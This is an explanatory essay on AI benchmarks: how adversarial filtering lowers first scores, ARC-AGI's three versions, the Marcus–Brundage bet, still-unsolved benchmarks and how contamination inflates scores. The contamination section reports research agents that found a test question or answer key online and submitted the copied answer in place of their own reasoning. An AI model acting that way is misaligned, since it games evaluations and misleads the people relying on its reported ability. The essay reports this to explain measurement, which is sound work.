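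Facebook turned the procedure into a permanent website, Dynabench, in 2020. Visitors wrote questions to fool the current best model, and the organisers could start a new round whenever a better model arrived. Repeating the rounds applies claim (c), that every system fails some benchmark, to successive models.

All these tests have low first scores because of how the builders chose the questions. Suppose a builder has 10,000 questions and a model that gets each one right nine times in ten, at random. The builder runs the model once and keeps the 1,000 or so questions it got wrong, so the model scores zero on the new benchmark. If the builder runs the same model again, it will score about 90%, because all its mistakes were bad luck. If the mistakes had all come from things the model could not do, it would score zero again. Real models fall somewhere between these cases, and the first score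 is not enough to determine where. A different model of the same overall ability will also tend to score higher than the one used to filter the questions, because it has different weak points.

The filter also keeps questions whose listed answers are wrong. Suppose 300 of the 10,000, or 3%, are faulty in this way. The model fails about 970 of the 9,700 sound questions and, unless it makes the same mistakes as the answer key, all 300 faulty ones. The new benchmark has about 1,270 questions, 24% of them with wrong answers. If the model is right 99 times in 100, only about 97 sound questions remain, and 76% of the benchmark's questions have wrong answers. Filtering with a better model therefore requires much more careful checking of the answers.

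Humanity's Last Exam shows both effects on a large scale. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in January 2025 with questions from nearly 1,000 experts, on subjects from ancient inscriptions to hummingbird bones. The organisers tested each submitted question on several leading models and kept those with short written answers only if every model failed. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this stage, and expert reviewers cut these to the final 2,500.

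The best model at launch scored about 9%. Less than two weeks later OpenAI's Deep Research scored 26.6%, though it could search the web and the models at launch could not. The organisers had thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. Models without tools improved more slowly than that. Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and 44.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. The February figure is already dated, so it is best treated as a minimum for current systems.

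Nobody knows exactly what a perfect system would score on the exam, because some of the official answers may be wrong. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the official answers to the chemistry and biology questions. The organisers' follow-up found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in those subjects and in health. Neither group showed that its rate held for the whole exam, but if either did, a perfect system would score only 70% to 80%.

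### A new rule for every question

François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 and had a more principled reason to expect deep learning to fail it. Every task has its own rule, so remembering other tasks should not help. Each task also gives only a handful of examples, far too few for a network that learns patterns from thousands. People need only basic ideas, such as objects, counting and inside versus outside, to solve the tasks.

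Here is an invented task in the ARC style. The numbers stand for colours, and language models usually receive the grids in this form.

```
Example 1      Example 2      Test
0 0 0 0 0      3 3 3 0 0      3 3 3 3 0
0 3 3 3 0      3 0 0 0 0      3 0 0 3 0
0 3 0 3 0      3 3 3 0 0      3 3 3 3 0
0 3 3 3 0      0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
```

In the answer to example 1, the middle 0 becomes a 6, while in example 2 nothing changes. Most people will see that the rule is to fill closed shapes, and will change the two 0s inside the test shape to 6s. A program has to consider the whole shape to do this. Looking only at each cell's immediate neighbours isn't enough, because the left-hand 0 inside the test shape has 3s above, below and to the left and a 0 to the right, as does a cell in example 2 that stays the same.

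The table shows the main scores on the three versions of ARC-AGI. The two competition results come from a different private set of tasks than the later results, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | Competition winner, program search | about 20% |
| Late 2024 | 1 | Test-time training | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | 1 | OpenAI o3 (preview) | 88% |
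| April 2025 | 2 | OpenAI o3 | 3% |
| December 2025 | 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | 2 | System built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% |
| February 2026 | 2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 85% |
| March 2026 | 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| September 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% |

ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years. The 2020 winner tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples, and made no important use of deep learning. The approach that scored 53.5% kept training a network on the examples in the very task it was about to answer. Then o3, a reasoning model, reached 88% at over $1,000 per task. A forum analysis, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), puts the cost of a 75% score at $200 per task for o3 and, less than a year later, $0.49 for Gemini 3 Pro, about 400 times less.

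Chollet's argument was partly right. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from his foundation, notes that the newest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 if they had to answer without reasoning first. So, as he had expected, more data and bigger networks were not enough. But another kind of deep learning did succeed, though o3 had also trained on three-quarters of the public practice tasks.

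The foundation suspects that later models had much more practice. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of ARC-style tasks, check the solutions with a program, and train on the successful reasoning. A new task will then usually resemble one the model has already seen. The foundation's evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given only grids of numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the standard ARC colours, although nobody had told it that this was an ARC test. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC material, but weak evidence of mass practice, because the model could have learned the colours from the many papers and web pages about ARC.

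ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 and kept the format of the first version. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced it, reports that the new version has fewer tasks that a program could solve by trying every possibility, and a wider range of difficulty. Tasks often combine several rules. More than 400 people without training took part in the calibration. They averaged about five minutes per task, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. In December 2025 ARC Prize reported 37.6% for the best commercial model and 54% for a system built on Gemini 3 Pro. Google's Deep Think reached 85% two months later, about 11 months after the benchmark's release.

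ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys and sometimes a pointer. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or even the goal, so the player has to work them out by experimenting. Each level is harder than the last and builds on it. The score depends on how many moves the player makes compared with human players, so blind trial and error scores close to zero.

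The builders tried to make each game new. They treated two games as too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They also rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 attempts. Most of the 135 games are private, and the builders made these harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

For the human calibration, 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. They had no instructions, and a successful attempt typically took about eight minutes. Ten people tried each game, and the builders used it only if at least two of them finished every level. As with ARC-AGI-2, the human score of 100% is therefore the result for a panel, not for a typical person.

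No leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 0.37%, while the revised report in April put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. Chollet said any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

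The improvement came within six months, partly from changes to memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories. With these settings, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the official conditions.

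ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. Astra wrote itself compact, algebra-like notes of the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the moves still to make. With OpenAI's memory features, it used fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96% of levels. Just over five months earlier, the foundation had expected people to keep using fewer moves than machines, even after machines could finish the games. Outsiders can't rule out that Astra had practised on similar games, because OpenAI has not published its training data.

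The three versions of ARC-AGI lasted about 61, 11 and 5 months, if one accepts the 99.9% score for the third. Their lifetimes appear to be shrinking, a pattern the eight well-known benchmarks did not show. But three cases are not many, and the large AI companies took little interest in the first version before 2024, when the foundation offered more than $1 million in prizes. By the time the third came out, they were reporting ARC scores with their new models.

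A fourth version seems to be in development. TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of a technology broadcast, reported in March that the foundation had started work on it and planned a fifth. In September ARC Prize wrote that it was considering how to test whether AI can improve itself and produce open-ended innovations, but it announced no name or date. Tests of either ability would be very different from puzzles that an untrained person can solve in a few minutes.

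### Tasks that sceptics named in advance

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who had both worked on the paper about the Winograd challenge's defeat, took a different approach in 2022. Their list for the end of 2029 has five whole tasks instead of questions:

- watch a film and explain what is going on
- read a novel and answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
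- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

Nobody can train a model on the answers to such a test, because the films and novels do not exist yet. Marcus said he would concede if AI managed three of the five. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered to bet on the forecast in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, but Musk did not accept.

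Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, made a related bet with Marcus in December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, including four of the original five. Marcus and Brundage left out the cooking task because they did not want the bet to depend on advances in robots. (In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens it had never seen, which is still well short of cooking in them.) Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. A panel of judges will decide the outcome, so the statuses below are unofficial readings of the public evidence.

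| Task | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and know when to laugh | Undecided |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including what it only implies | Undecided, but easy to test |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality with nothing made up | Undecided |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Done for one family of simple games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Undecided |
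| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Partly done |
| Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | Not shown; no objective test |
| Write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar | Not shown; no objective test |
| Make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | Not shown; some candidates in mathematics |
| Turn arbitrary proofs into computer-checkable form | Partly done |

The evidence is strongest for the video game task. Astra learned dozens of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games and solved original puzzles in them, often in fewer moves than people needed. But these games are turn-based and have simple graphics. The bet covers "almost any" new game, so a judge could reasonably ask to see Astra play a fast three-dimensional one.

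For code, the nearest evidence is that AI systems have succeeded on many MirrorCode tasks, but in those tasks they can compare their program with a working copy. Someone who asks for a new program in plain English can't supply a working copy, and it is hard to establish that 10,000 lines of code are bug-free.

Proofs are easier to judge because a computer can check them. In 2025 the start-up Math, Inc. reported that its system, with help from human experts, had taken three weeks to convert a proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem into a form a computer can check. The bet is more demanding because the system must succeed on all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics.

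Novels would also make a practical test. In 2024 Marzena Karpinska and colleagues collected pairs of statements about recently published novels, one true and one false, much like the two halves of a Winograd schema. GPT-4o judged both statements correctly in 56% of pairs, but that result is too old to show how well the systems of 2026 would do. Anyone can check whether the cases cited in a legal brief exist, and courts were still catching lawyers citing invented ones in 2025. Those lawyers used whatever tool they had at hand, usually without checking its output, so their mistakes show little about what the best system could do within the bet's budget.

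Brundage needs AI to complete at least one of the three prize-level tasks, because the other seven would leave him one short. The Nobel task may be his best chance. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. The judges would have to decide whether a proof in pure mathematics counts as a "paradigm-shifting" scientific discovery, and how much people had helped.

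Brundage also gave generous odds. He pays $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus pays $2,000 if Brundage wins, so on the money alone the bet is worth taking only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. In January 2025 the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. But the site's forecasters gave AI a 96% chance of managing at least three of the five tasks on the 2022 list before 2030, and that list contains nothing as hard as a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize.

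## Which benchmarks are still unsolved, and why?

Claim (a), that every benchmark built so far has been solved, was still false in November 2026. In the latest published results, no system had reached the ceiling of any benchmark in this table.

| Benchmark | Builders | Best published result | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI | 15.8% of projects | Long professional work |
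| Agents' Last Exam | Group led by UC Berkeley | 45.9% of public tasks | Long professional work |
| GDPx | SemiAnalysis | 12% | Long professional work |
| ShellBench | OpenClaw Foundation and partners | Under half of tasks right in three runs out of three | Long, messy errands |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Epoch AI | No overall score | Nobody knows the answers |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Epoch AI | 3% (2 of 68) | Nobody knows the answers |
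| Humanity's First Exam | Google | 92.4% of question families right every time | Easy questions, but no slips allowed |
| MirrorCode | Epoch AI, METR | A program of about 16,000 lines | Length |

Besides these eight, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a results page from a company that sells training data, lists fourteen benchmarks on which the leading system scores below 50%. They cover work such as insurance underwriting and building financial models in spreadsheets. Some of the leaderboards leave out the newest models, so a few of the scores are probably out of date. It is harder to tell whether such benchmarks are unsolved because deep learning can't do the tasks or only because the benchmarks are new.

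### Burnham's advice to builders

In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham describes the usual kind of reasoning benchmark. Its tasks contain only text, take an expert several hours at most, are easy to grade, and are still within the reach of experts but not of AI. He thinks this combination no longer produces a useful test. His advice is to give up at least one of the four features:

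- Text only. Burnham's impression is that AI systems reason less well about pictures and space than about text, so one person can still make an interesting visual benchmark in a week.
- Short tasks. He suggests long runs of a card game such as Magic: The Gathering. People get good at a game by playing it many times, and he has seen little evidence that AI systems do.
- Easy grading. Builders can borrow judges who already exist. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked Google's proofs by the process they use for students. Burnham would also like to see AI systems enter short-story contests and compete for best-paper awards.
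- Expert human superiority. Builders can set problems that no expert has solved, or tasks with no best possible score, such as making a piece of software run faster.

This is good advice for making a test that current systems fail, but the test may not stay unsolved. Burnham named ARC-AGI and other video-game benchmarks as examples of the visual kind. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in one of its two harnesses. Length doesn't always keep a test hard either. Earlier models had scored under 40% on GraphWalks, which tests keeping track of a very long text, but Claude Mythos scored 80%.

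### Long professional work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark made from real freelance jobs. The benchmark has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in all, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. A human grader compares the AI system's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the system's work is at least as good.

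At launch in October 2025, the best system passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had passed 38 (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder both give 16.1%, which isn't a whole number of projects. The models in the July update also had better harnesses than their predecessors, which may explain part of the rise.

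Many of the failures have been crude. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham described a test in which a system was asked to draw the Superman logo and submitted an unrecognisable blob. He thinks the graders mostly judge whether the work is roughly what was asked for. That is enough to reject the blob, but it may be too coarse once systems produce decent work that a client would still send back.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoids the expense of human grading by using tasks whose results a program can check. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields of computer-based work. Experts supplied projects they had already finished, which had taken them days or weeks. A request to rebuild an existing game would be accepted, because a program can make the same moves in both versions and compare what happens, but a request to design a role-playing game with monsters would be rejected,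 since nothing defines a correct result.

If the task is to write instructions for a cutting machine, the marking program first checks whether the tool would collide with anything. If it would, the system scores zero, however good the rest of its work is. A system passes a task only if it gets full marks.

In June 2026 the best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 24% of the public tasks. It passed 38% of the easiest group but none of the 38 hardest tasks, and no other system passed more than one of them. The builders limited each run to five hours, but only 3.8% of runs reached the limit, so lack of time explains few of the failures.

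By November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed 45.9% of a revised set of 122 public tasks, according to Snorkel AI, which helps to fund the benchmark. The two sets differ, and the November results don't separate out the hardest tasks, so the gain may have come mostly from easier ones. Carbon's average score with partial credit was 77.4%, which means it earned about 58% of the available credit on the tasks it failed.

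Sun and colleagues also found that about three-quarters of the failures of an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They conclude that it lacked specialist knowledge more than the ability to carry out the steps. It tended to write improvised scripts where a professional would use the proper software. More training in these fields might well fix that, so the failures look more like a gap in training than a limit of deep learning.

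GDPx has the lowest top score of the group and needs the most careful reading. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) published it in *GDPx* on 2 November for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip and AI industries. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini 4 Carbon sfiora Claude Opus 5.5 ma costa un terzo*, it has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, biology, law and trading. The default time limit is eight hours per task. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance task in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the system has to find the facts it needs among some 2,000 files.

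Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Carbon scored above zero in finance, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*.

Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains that Opus 5.5's 12% is an average over three attempts, with each field weighted equally. Some fields allow partial credit and others are pass or fail, so the score is not the share of tasks completed. Since Opus 5.5 scored zero in two of the eleven fields, it must have averaged about 14.7% in the other nine. Some low marks come from safety filters, which sometimes stop Opus 5.5 and Astra from working on cybersecurity, biology or alignment tasks. Astra ranks first when those three fields are excluded.

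Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that the best models solve less than a fifth of the time. Low scores are partly a result of that selection, as they were for the filtered question sets of 2018 and 2019. Astra passed 42.6% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, which also consists of long professional work. The zeros in law are the least informative results, because either impossibly hard tasks or a faulty verifier could produce them. Testing practising lawyers on the same tasks would help show which it was.

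Fourteen companies that sell training data to AI developers wrote the tasks. They benefit if developers believe models need more practice at this kind of work. SemiAnalysis screened the companies and says it accepted only those whose tasks passed its quality checks on the first try. If developers buy similar tasks and train on them, the scores may rise quickly.

ShellBench, also from November, covers personal errands more than professional work. The OpenClaw Foundation made it with Hugging Face, Red Hat, UC Berkeley and others, using more than 10 million anonymised interactions with AI agents. Agents work with emails, calendars, receipts and chats, some of which are out of date or phishing attempts. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of their attempts, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by UA.News in *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*.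 GPT-6 Astra did best, but when each task was run three times under identical conditions, it succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks.

Agents sometimes failed to notice something that nobody had pointed out. For example, they overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of cases. About a tenth of the attempts that reached the right result still broke at least one safety rule, so a verifier that checked only the result would have passed them.

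None of these four benchmarks comes with an argument that deep learning must fail it. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in about nine months, and the other three were less than six months old in November. Sun and colleagues even hope for saturation, because it would mean that AI systems could do the work. The hardest tasks in Agents' Last Exam may remain unsolved for years, but so far these benchmarks seem to be unsolved because they are new rather than because they resist deep learning.

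### Problems that nobody has solved

Paul Erdős died in 1996, so people have had about thirty years or more to work on each conjecture in FrontierMath Erdős. The conjectures are therefore not hard just because the benchmark is new.

Some tests can be marked without an answer key, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. For example, nobody knew three whole numbers, positive or negative, whose cubes add up to 42 until 2019, when the mathematicians Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three, each 17 digits long. Decades earlier, a programmer could have written the few lines of code needed to cube three numbers and compare their sum with 42.

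FrontierMath: Open Problems relies on the same idea. Each mathematician who contributes a problem also supplies a program that tests proposed solutions. Epoch AI treats each problem as a case study because an overall percentage would mean little for a small set of very different problems.

A checking program of this kind cannot accept a proof that no solution exists. If no three cubes had added up to 42, and an AI system had proved it, the program could not have confirmed this because it could only test triples of numbers.

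FrontierMath Erdős avoids this because it accepts either a proof or a disproof in Lean. But people must still translate each conjecture into Lean correctly. If they make a mistake, a system might prove an easier statement than the one Erdős conjectured, and Lean would accept the proof.

Astra's spending limit was $300 per problem, or $20,400 for the whole set. A company that badly wanted to settle one famous conjecture could spend that much on it alone. With a larger budget, the same model might score well above 3%.

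The most common definition of "solved", which compares AI with people, gives an absurd result for this benchmark. Nobody had solved any of the 68 problems when the builders chose them, so the human baseline was zero. Astra has already beaten that baseline by scoring 3%, so the benchmark counts as solved.

Some of the remaining conjectures may stay open for a very long time, and a few might have no proof or disproof at all. That would make the benchmark last, but it would not show that deep learning lacks something people have, because people can't solve those problems either. Astra has solved two of the benchmark's conjectures, so there is no obvious reason that deep learning can't solve open problems as a class.

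### Easy questions with no slips allowed

Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach, using questions that most people can answer. The paper contrasts AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with AI mistakes on tasks that people find trivial. One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

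Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants. The models answer every question four times, and the strictest score counts a family only if all 16 answers are right. The top five models get 96% to 98% of single attempts right but average only 85.8% on the strictest score. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reaches 92.4% on that score, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

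The drop from about 97% to 85.8% looks bad, but it is much smaller than chance alone would produce. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 16 answers right with probability 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. In both columns below, the model makes about 65 errors in 2,176 attempts:

| | If errors were independent | Top five models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Families with all 16 answers right | 61% (about 84) | 85.8% (about 117) |
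| Families with at least one error | about 52 | about 19 |
| Errors in each of those families | 1.2 | 3.4 |

The models are therefore dependable on most families and fail repeatedly on a few. Even on those few they sometimes succeed, since all five models score 100% on the looser measure, which gives credit for success within four attempts.

Failures of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This fits Burnham's impression that vision lags behind, and it gives developers a fairly clear target.

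The builders also chose the original questions partly because models had failed them. They ran five models four times each on every candidate question and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. As with the earlier filtered tests, a question could pass this filter by chance. If every model answered correctly 99% of the time and erred at random, about 18% of the candidates would still pass, since 1 − 0.99²⁰ is about 0.18. The builders filtered the questions in May and June 2026, so newer models had the usual advantage over the five used for filtering.

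Humanity's First Exam was close to saturated under ordinary scoring when it was released. Only the requirement for 16 right answers leaves much room for improvement. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also notes that models had improved significantly on it over the previous six months, and invites the public to submit new questions that models get wrong.

A builder could keep a test like this unsolved by requiring more correct answers in a row, but people would eventually fail it too. People are also hard to compare with models on such a test, because a person who sees the same question four times remembers the previous answer.

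### Programs of any length

MirrorCode gets harder as the program that the system must re-create gets longer. Epoch AI developed it with METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Tom Adamczewski, MirrorCode's main engineer, expected it to be very hard for AI. He had tried to allow for progress in AI, but said on Epoch AI's podcast before the release that he had still made many of the early tasks too easy.

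The largest program that AI systems had definitely re-created has about 16,000 lines. It converts Markdown, a simple way of formatting text, into web pages. Adamczewski guesses that an experienced engineer would need several weeks to re-create it without AI, though he calls the guess extremely speculative. Systems had made substantial progress on the hardest task but had not finished it, even with a billion tokens. Pkl, a programming language that Apple released in 2024, is one of the 100,000-line programs at that level.

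He thinks that systems did better than he expected because the task is so precise. A system can compare its program with the original to see what it still has to fix, so it can keep working long after its notes and code have outgrown the amount of text it can hold at once. Length seems to matter less when progress is this easy to measure. The private equity task in GDPx and the school run in ShellBench offer no such feedback, because the system first has to work out what is relevant.

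Very long projects can still go wrong even when the goal is precise. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had AI agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Adamczewski's impression is that Carlini stopped because attempts to make the compiler more efficient had begun to introduce new bugs, although he may have just reached his spending limit of about $20,000. Matching the efficiency of GCC, the standard compiler, would have been much harder.

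It seems crazy to Adamczewski that an AI system could rebuild software that took hundreds of people many years to write, but given the results so far, he is unwilling to rule it out. His best guess is that a larger budget would be enough for the 100,000-line programs, which suggests that AI systems are limited more by money than by method on this task. Even if he is right, he could still set a task like the Linux kernel, more than a hundred times as long.

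## Can a model answer new questions by memory or lookup?

Critics of deep learning often say that models get high benchmark scores by memorising or looking up the answers. If this is true of most of the scores, the long list of solved benchmarks is weak evidence that deep learning will solve the next one.

### The argument in both orders of time

A model newer than a benchmark may have trained on its questions, because most benchmarks are on the public web, often with their answers.

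A model may be able to answer some questions from memory even if the benchmark is newer than its training cutoff. Benchmark builders often adapt exam questions, textbook exercises or bug reports, and the training data may include the originals. If the model can search the web during the test, it may also find answers posted after the cutoff.

A right answer alone never proves that the model worked it out, whether the question or the model came first. Memory or lookup could explain the answer, but that possibility doesn't show how often they do. Deveci and Ataman call it "generally unknown" whether saturation comes mainly from better models or from contamination. They point out that scores usually fall when a new benchmark arrives, but new benchmarks are usually harder, so the fall fits both explanations.

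Leaked items distort scores most on benchmarks that are still hard. If a share c of the items has leaked, and the model gets those items right with probability r instead of the p it would have managed without the leak, its score rises by c × (r − p). For example, if a tenth of the items leak and the model always gets those right, a model that would have scored 90% without the leak gains one point, and a model that would have scored 10% gains nine.

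### Five routes to an answer

A model can most directly answer a test question from memory when its training data contains a verbatim copy. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They found at least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the data for one stage of training. The Olmo team had reported the model's ZebraLogic score and had tried to filter out test items. It has since fixed the error. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists developers adding test items on purpose, to climb a leaderboard, among the usual ways that test items get into training data.

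Paraphrases and translations carry the same content in other words. Examples would be a German version of the pen problem, or one about boxes of pencils. One task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, is to write a function that turns a list of lists into a single flat list. Spiesberger and colleagues found another function in Olmo 3's data that does this, with different names and comments.

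Benchmark builders sometimes adapt items from material that is already public, so a model may have seen the answers even if it was trained before the benchmark existed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one such benchmark, SWE-bench. It came out in 2023, but its tasks are real bugs that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source projects.

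A developer can also train a model on many tasks of the same kind. A model that has never seen the pen problem may have practised a hundred thousand others that require dividing and rounding up. The suspected mass practice on ARC-style puzzles is an example.

The last route is web search during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a research agent from Alibaba working through a medical question until it finds the same question on Chegg, a homework-help website. The agent then drops its own reasoning and gives Chegg's answer. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from the search company Perplexity that had calculated an answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent then found a copy of the exam online and submitted the official answer instead.

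### Cheating and learning

If a model was trained on a benchmark's test items, its score is weak evidence of ability, because it may still fail on a problem it hasn't seen. This is true whether the developer included the items deliberately, which is cheating, or a web crawler picked them up by accident, which is not. It is also true if the training data contained a paraphrase that gives away the answer. But if the training data contained a similar problem with different numbers, and only the method carries over, the model has learned something, much as a pupil does from a worked example.

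Practising many tasks of one kind ordinarily counts as learning, as it does when pupils prepare for exams with past papers. But it limits what a score can show. If a model has done a hundred thousand packing problems and then orders the right number of pens, it has shown that it can do packing problems. That may be all the school secretary needs, but it is little evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar problems.

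A model can use older sources and web search to apply relevant knowledge or just to retrieve the answer. A doctor who recognises a disease from a textbook case is using her knowledge properly, but a student who recognises the exam question and remembers that the answer was C is not. An agent that looks up a drug's side effects is doing research, but if it finds the answer key and copies from it, its result does not measure its medical reasoning, even if the rules allowed web search.

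### New arithmetic problems

Models may have memorized answers to GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark from 2021, because it has been online for years. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and created GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, written by people without help from language models.

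The comparison is only fair if the two sets are equally hard, so the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. They also showed people five problems, including one new one, and asked which was the odd one out. People picked the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. Other people had 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could, and averaged 4.1 from the old set and 4.4 from the new one.

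Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets. So contamination probably inflated some scores, but it does not explain why GSM8K became saturated. Even Phi-2, a small model whose score fell 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems.

The leading models' developers may have cleaned the training data better, or the models may have become good enough not to need the leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The method is also less able to detect memorisation in strong models, since a model that solves 97% of new problems would score only three points higher on the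 old ones even if it had memorised them all.

A twin also can't detect practice on the same kind of task, because it measures what a model gains from the particular items, and such practice helps on both sets.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), mostly at Apple, changed the old problems instead of writing new ones. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. If the pen problem were a template, one version might have the school need 200 pens. The answer would then be 17, so a model that remembered "13" would be wrong.

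For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the scores on the 50 new versions. If the originals had no advantage, this should be true of about half the models. But the 21 results aren't independent, because every model took the same 100 original questions. If those were slightly easier than their variants, most models would show a gap even without contamination. The gap for GPT-4o was negligible.

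Mirzadeh and colleagues also treat the variation among the 50 versions as a sign of fragile reasoning. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 points for one small model and around 15 points for another. Chance could produce gaps that large. If a model gets 80% of questions right and its errors are independent, its score on a set of 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, and the highest and lowest of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart.

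When they added an irrelevant remark to the problems, accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65 points in the worst case. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. This looks more like a habit of using every number in the question than like remembering an answer. It suggests that the models of 2024 were following familiar solution patterns without checking that they fitted the problem.

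### The SWE-bench Verified audit

OpenAI found clearer signs of memorization in software tasks, which are harder to vary than short arithmetic problems. In 2024 it published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks selected from 1,699 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had screened for faults. The system gets a bug report and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check whether its own repair works. In February 2026 the best score was 80.9%.

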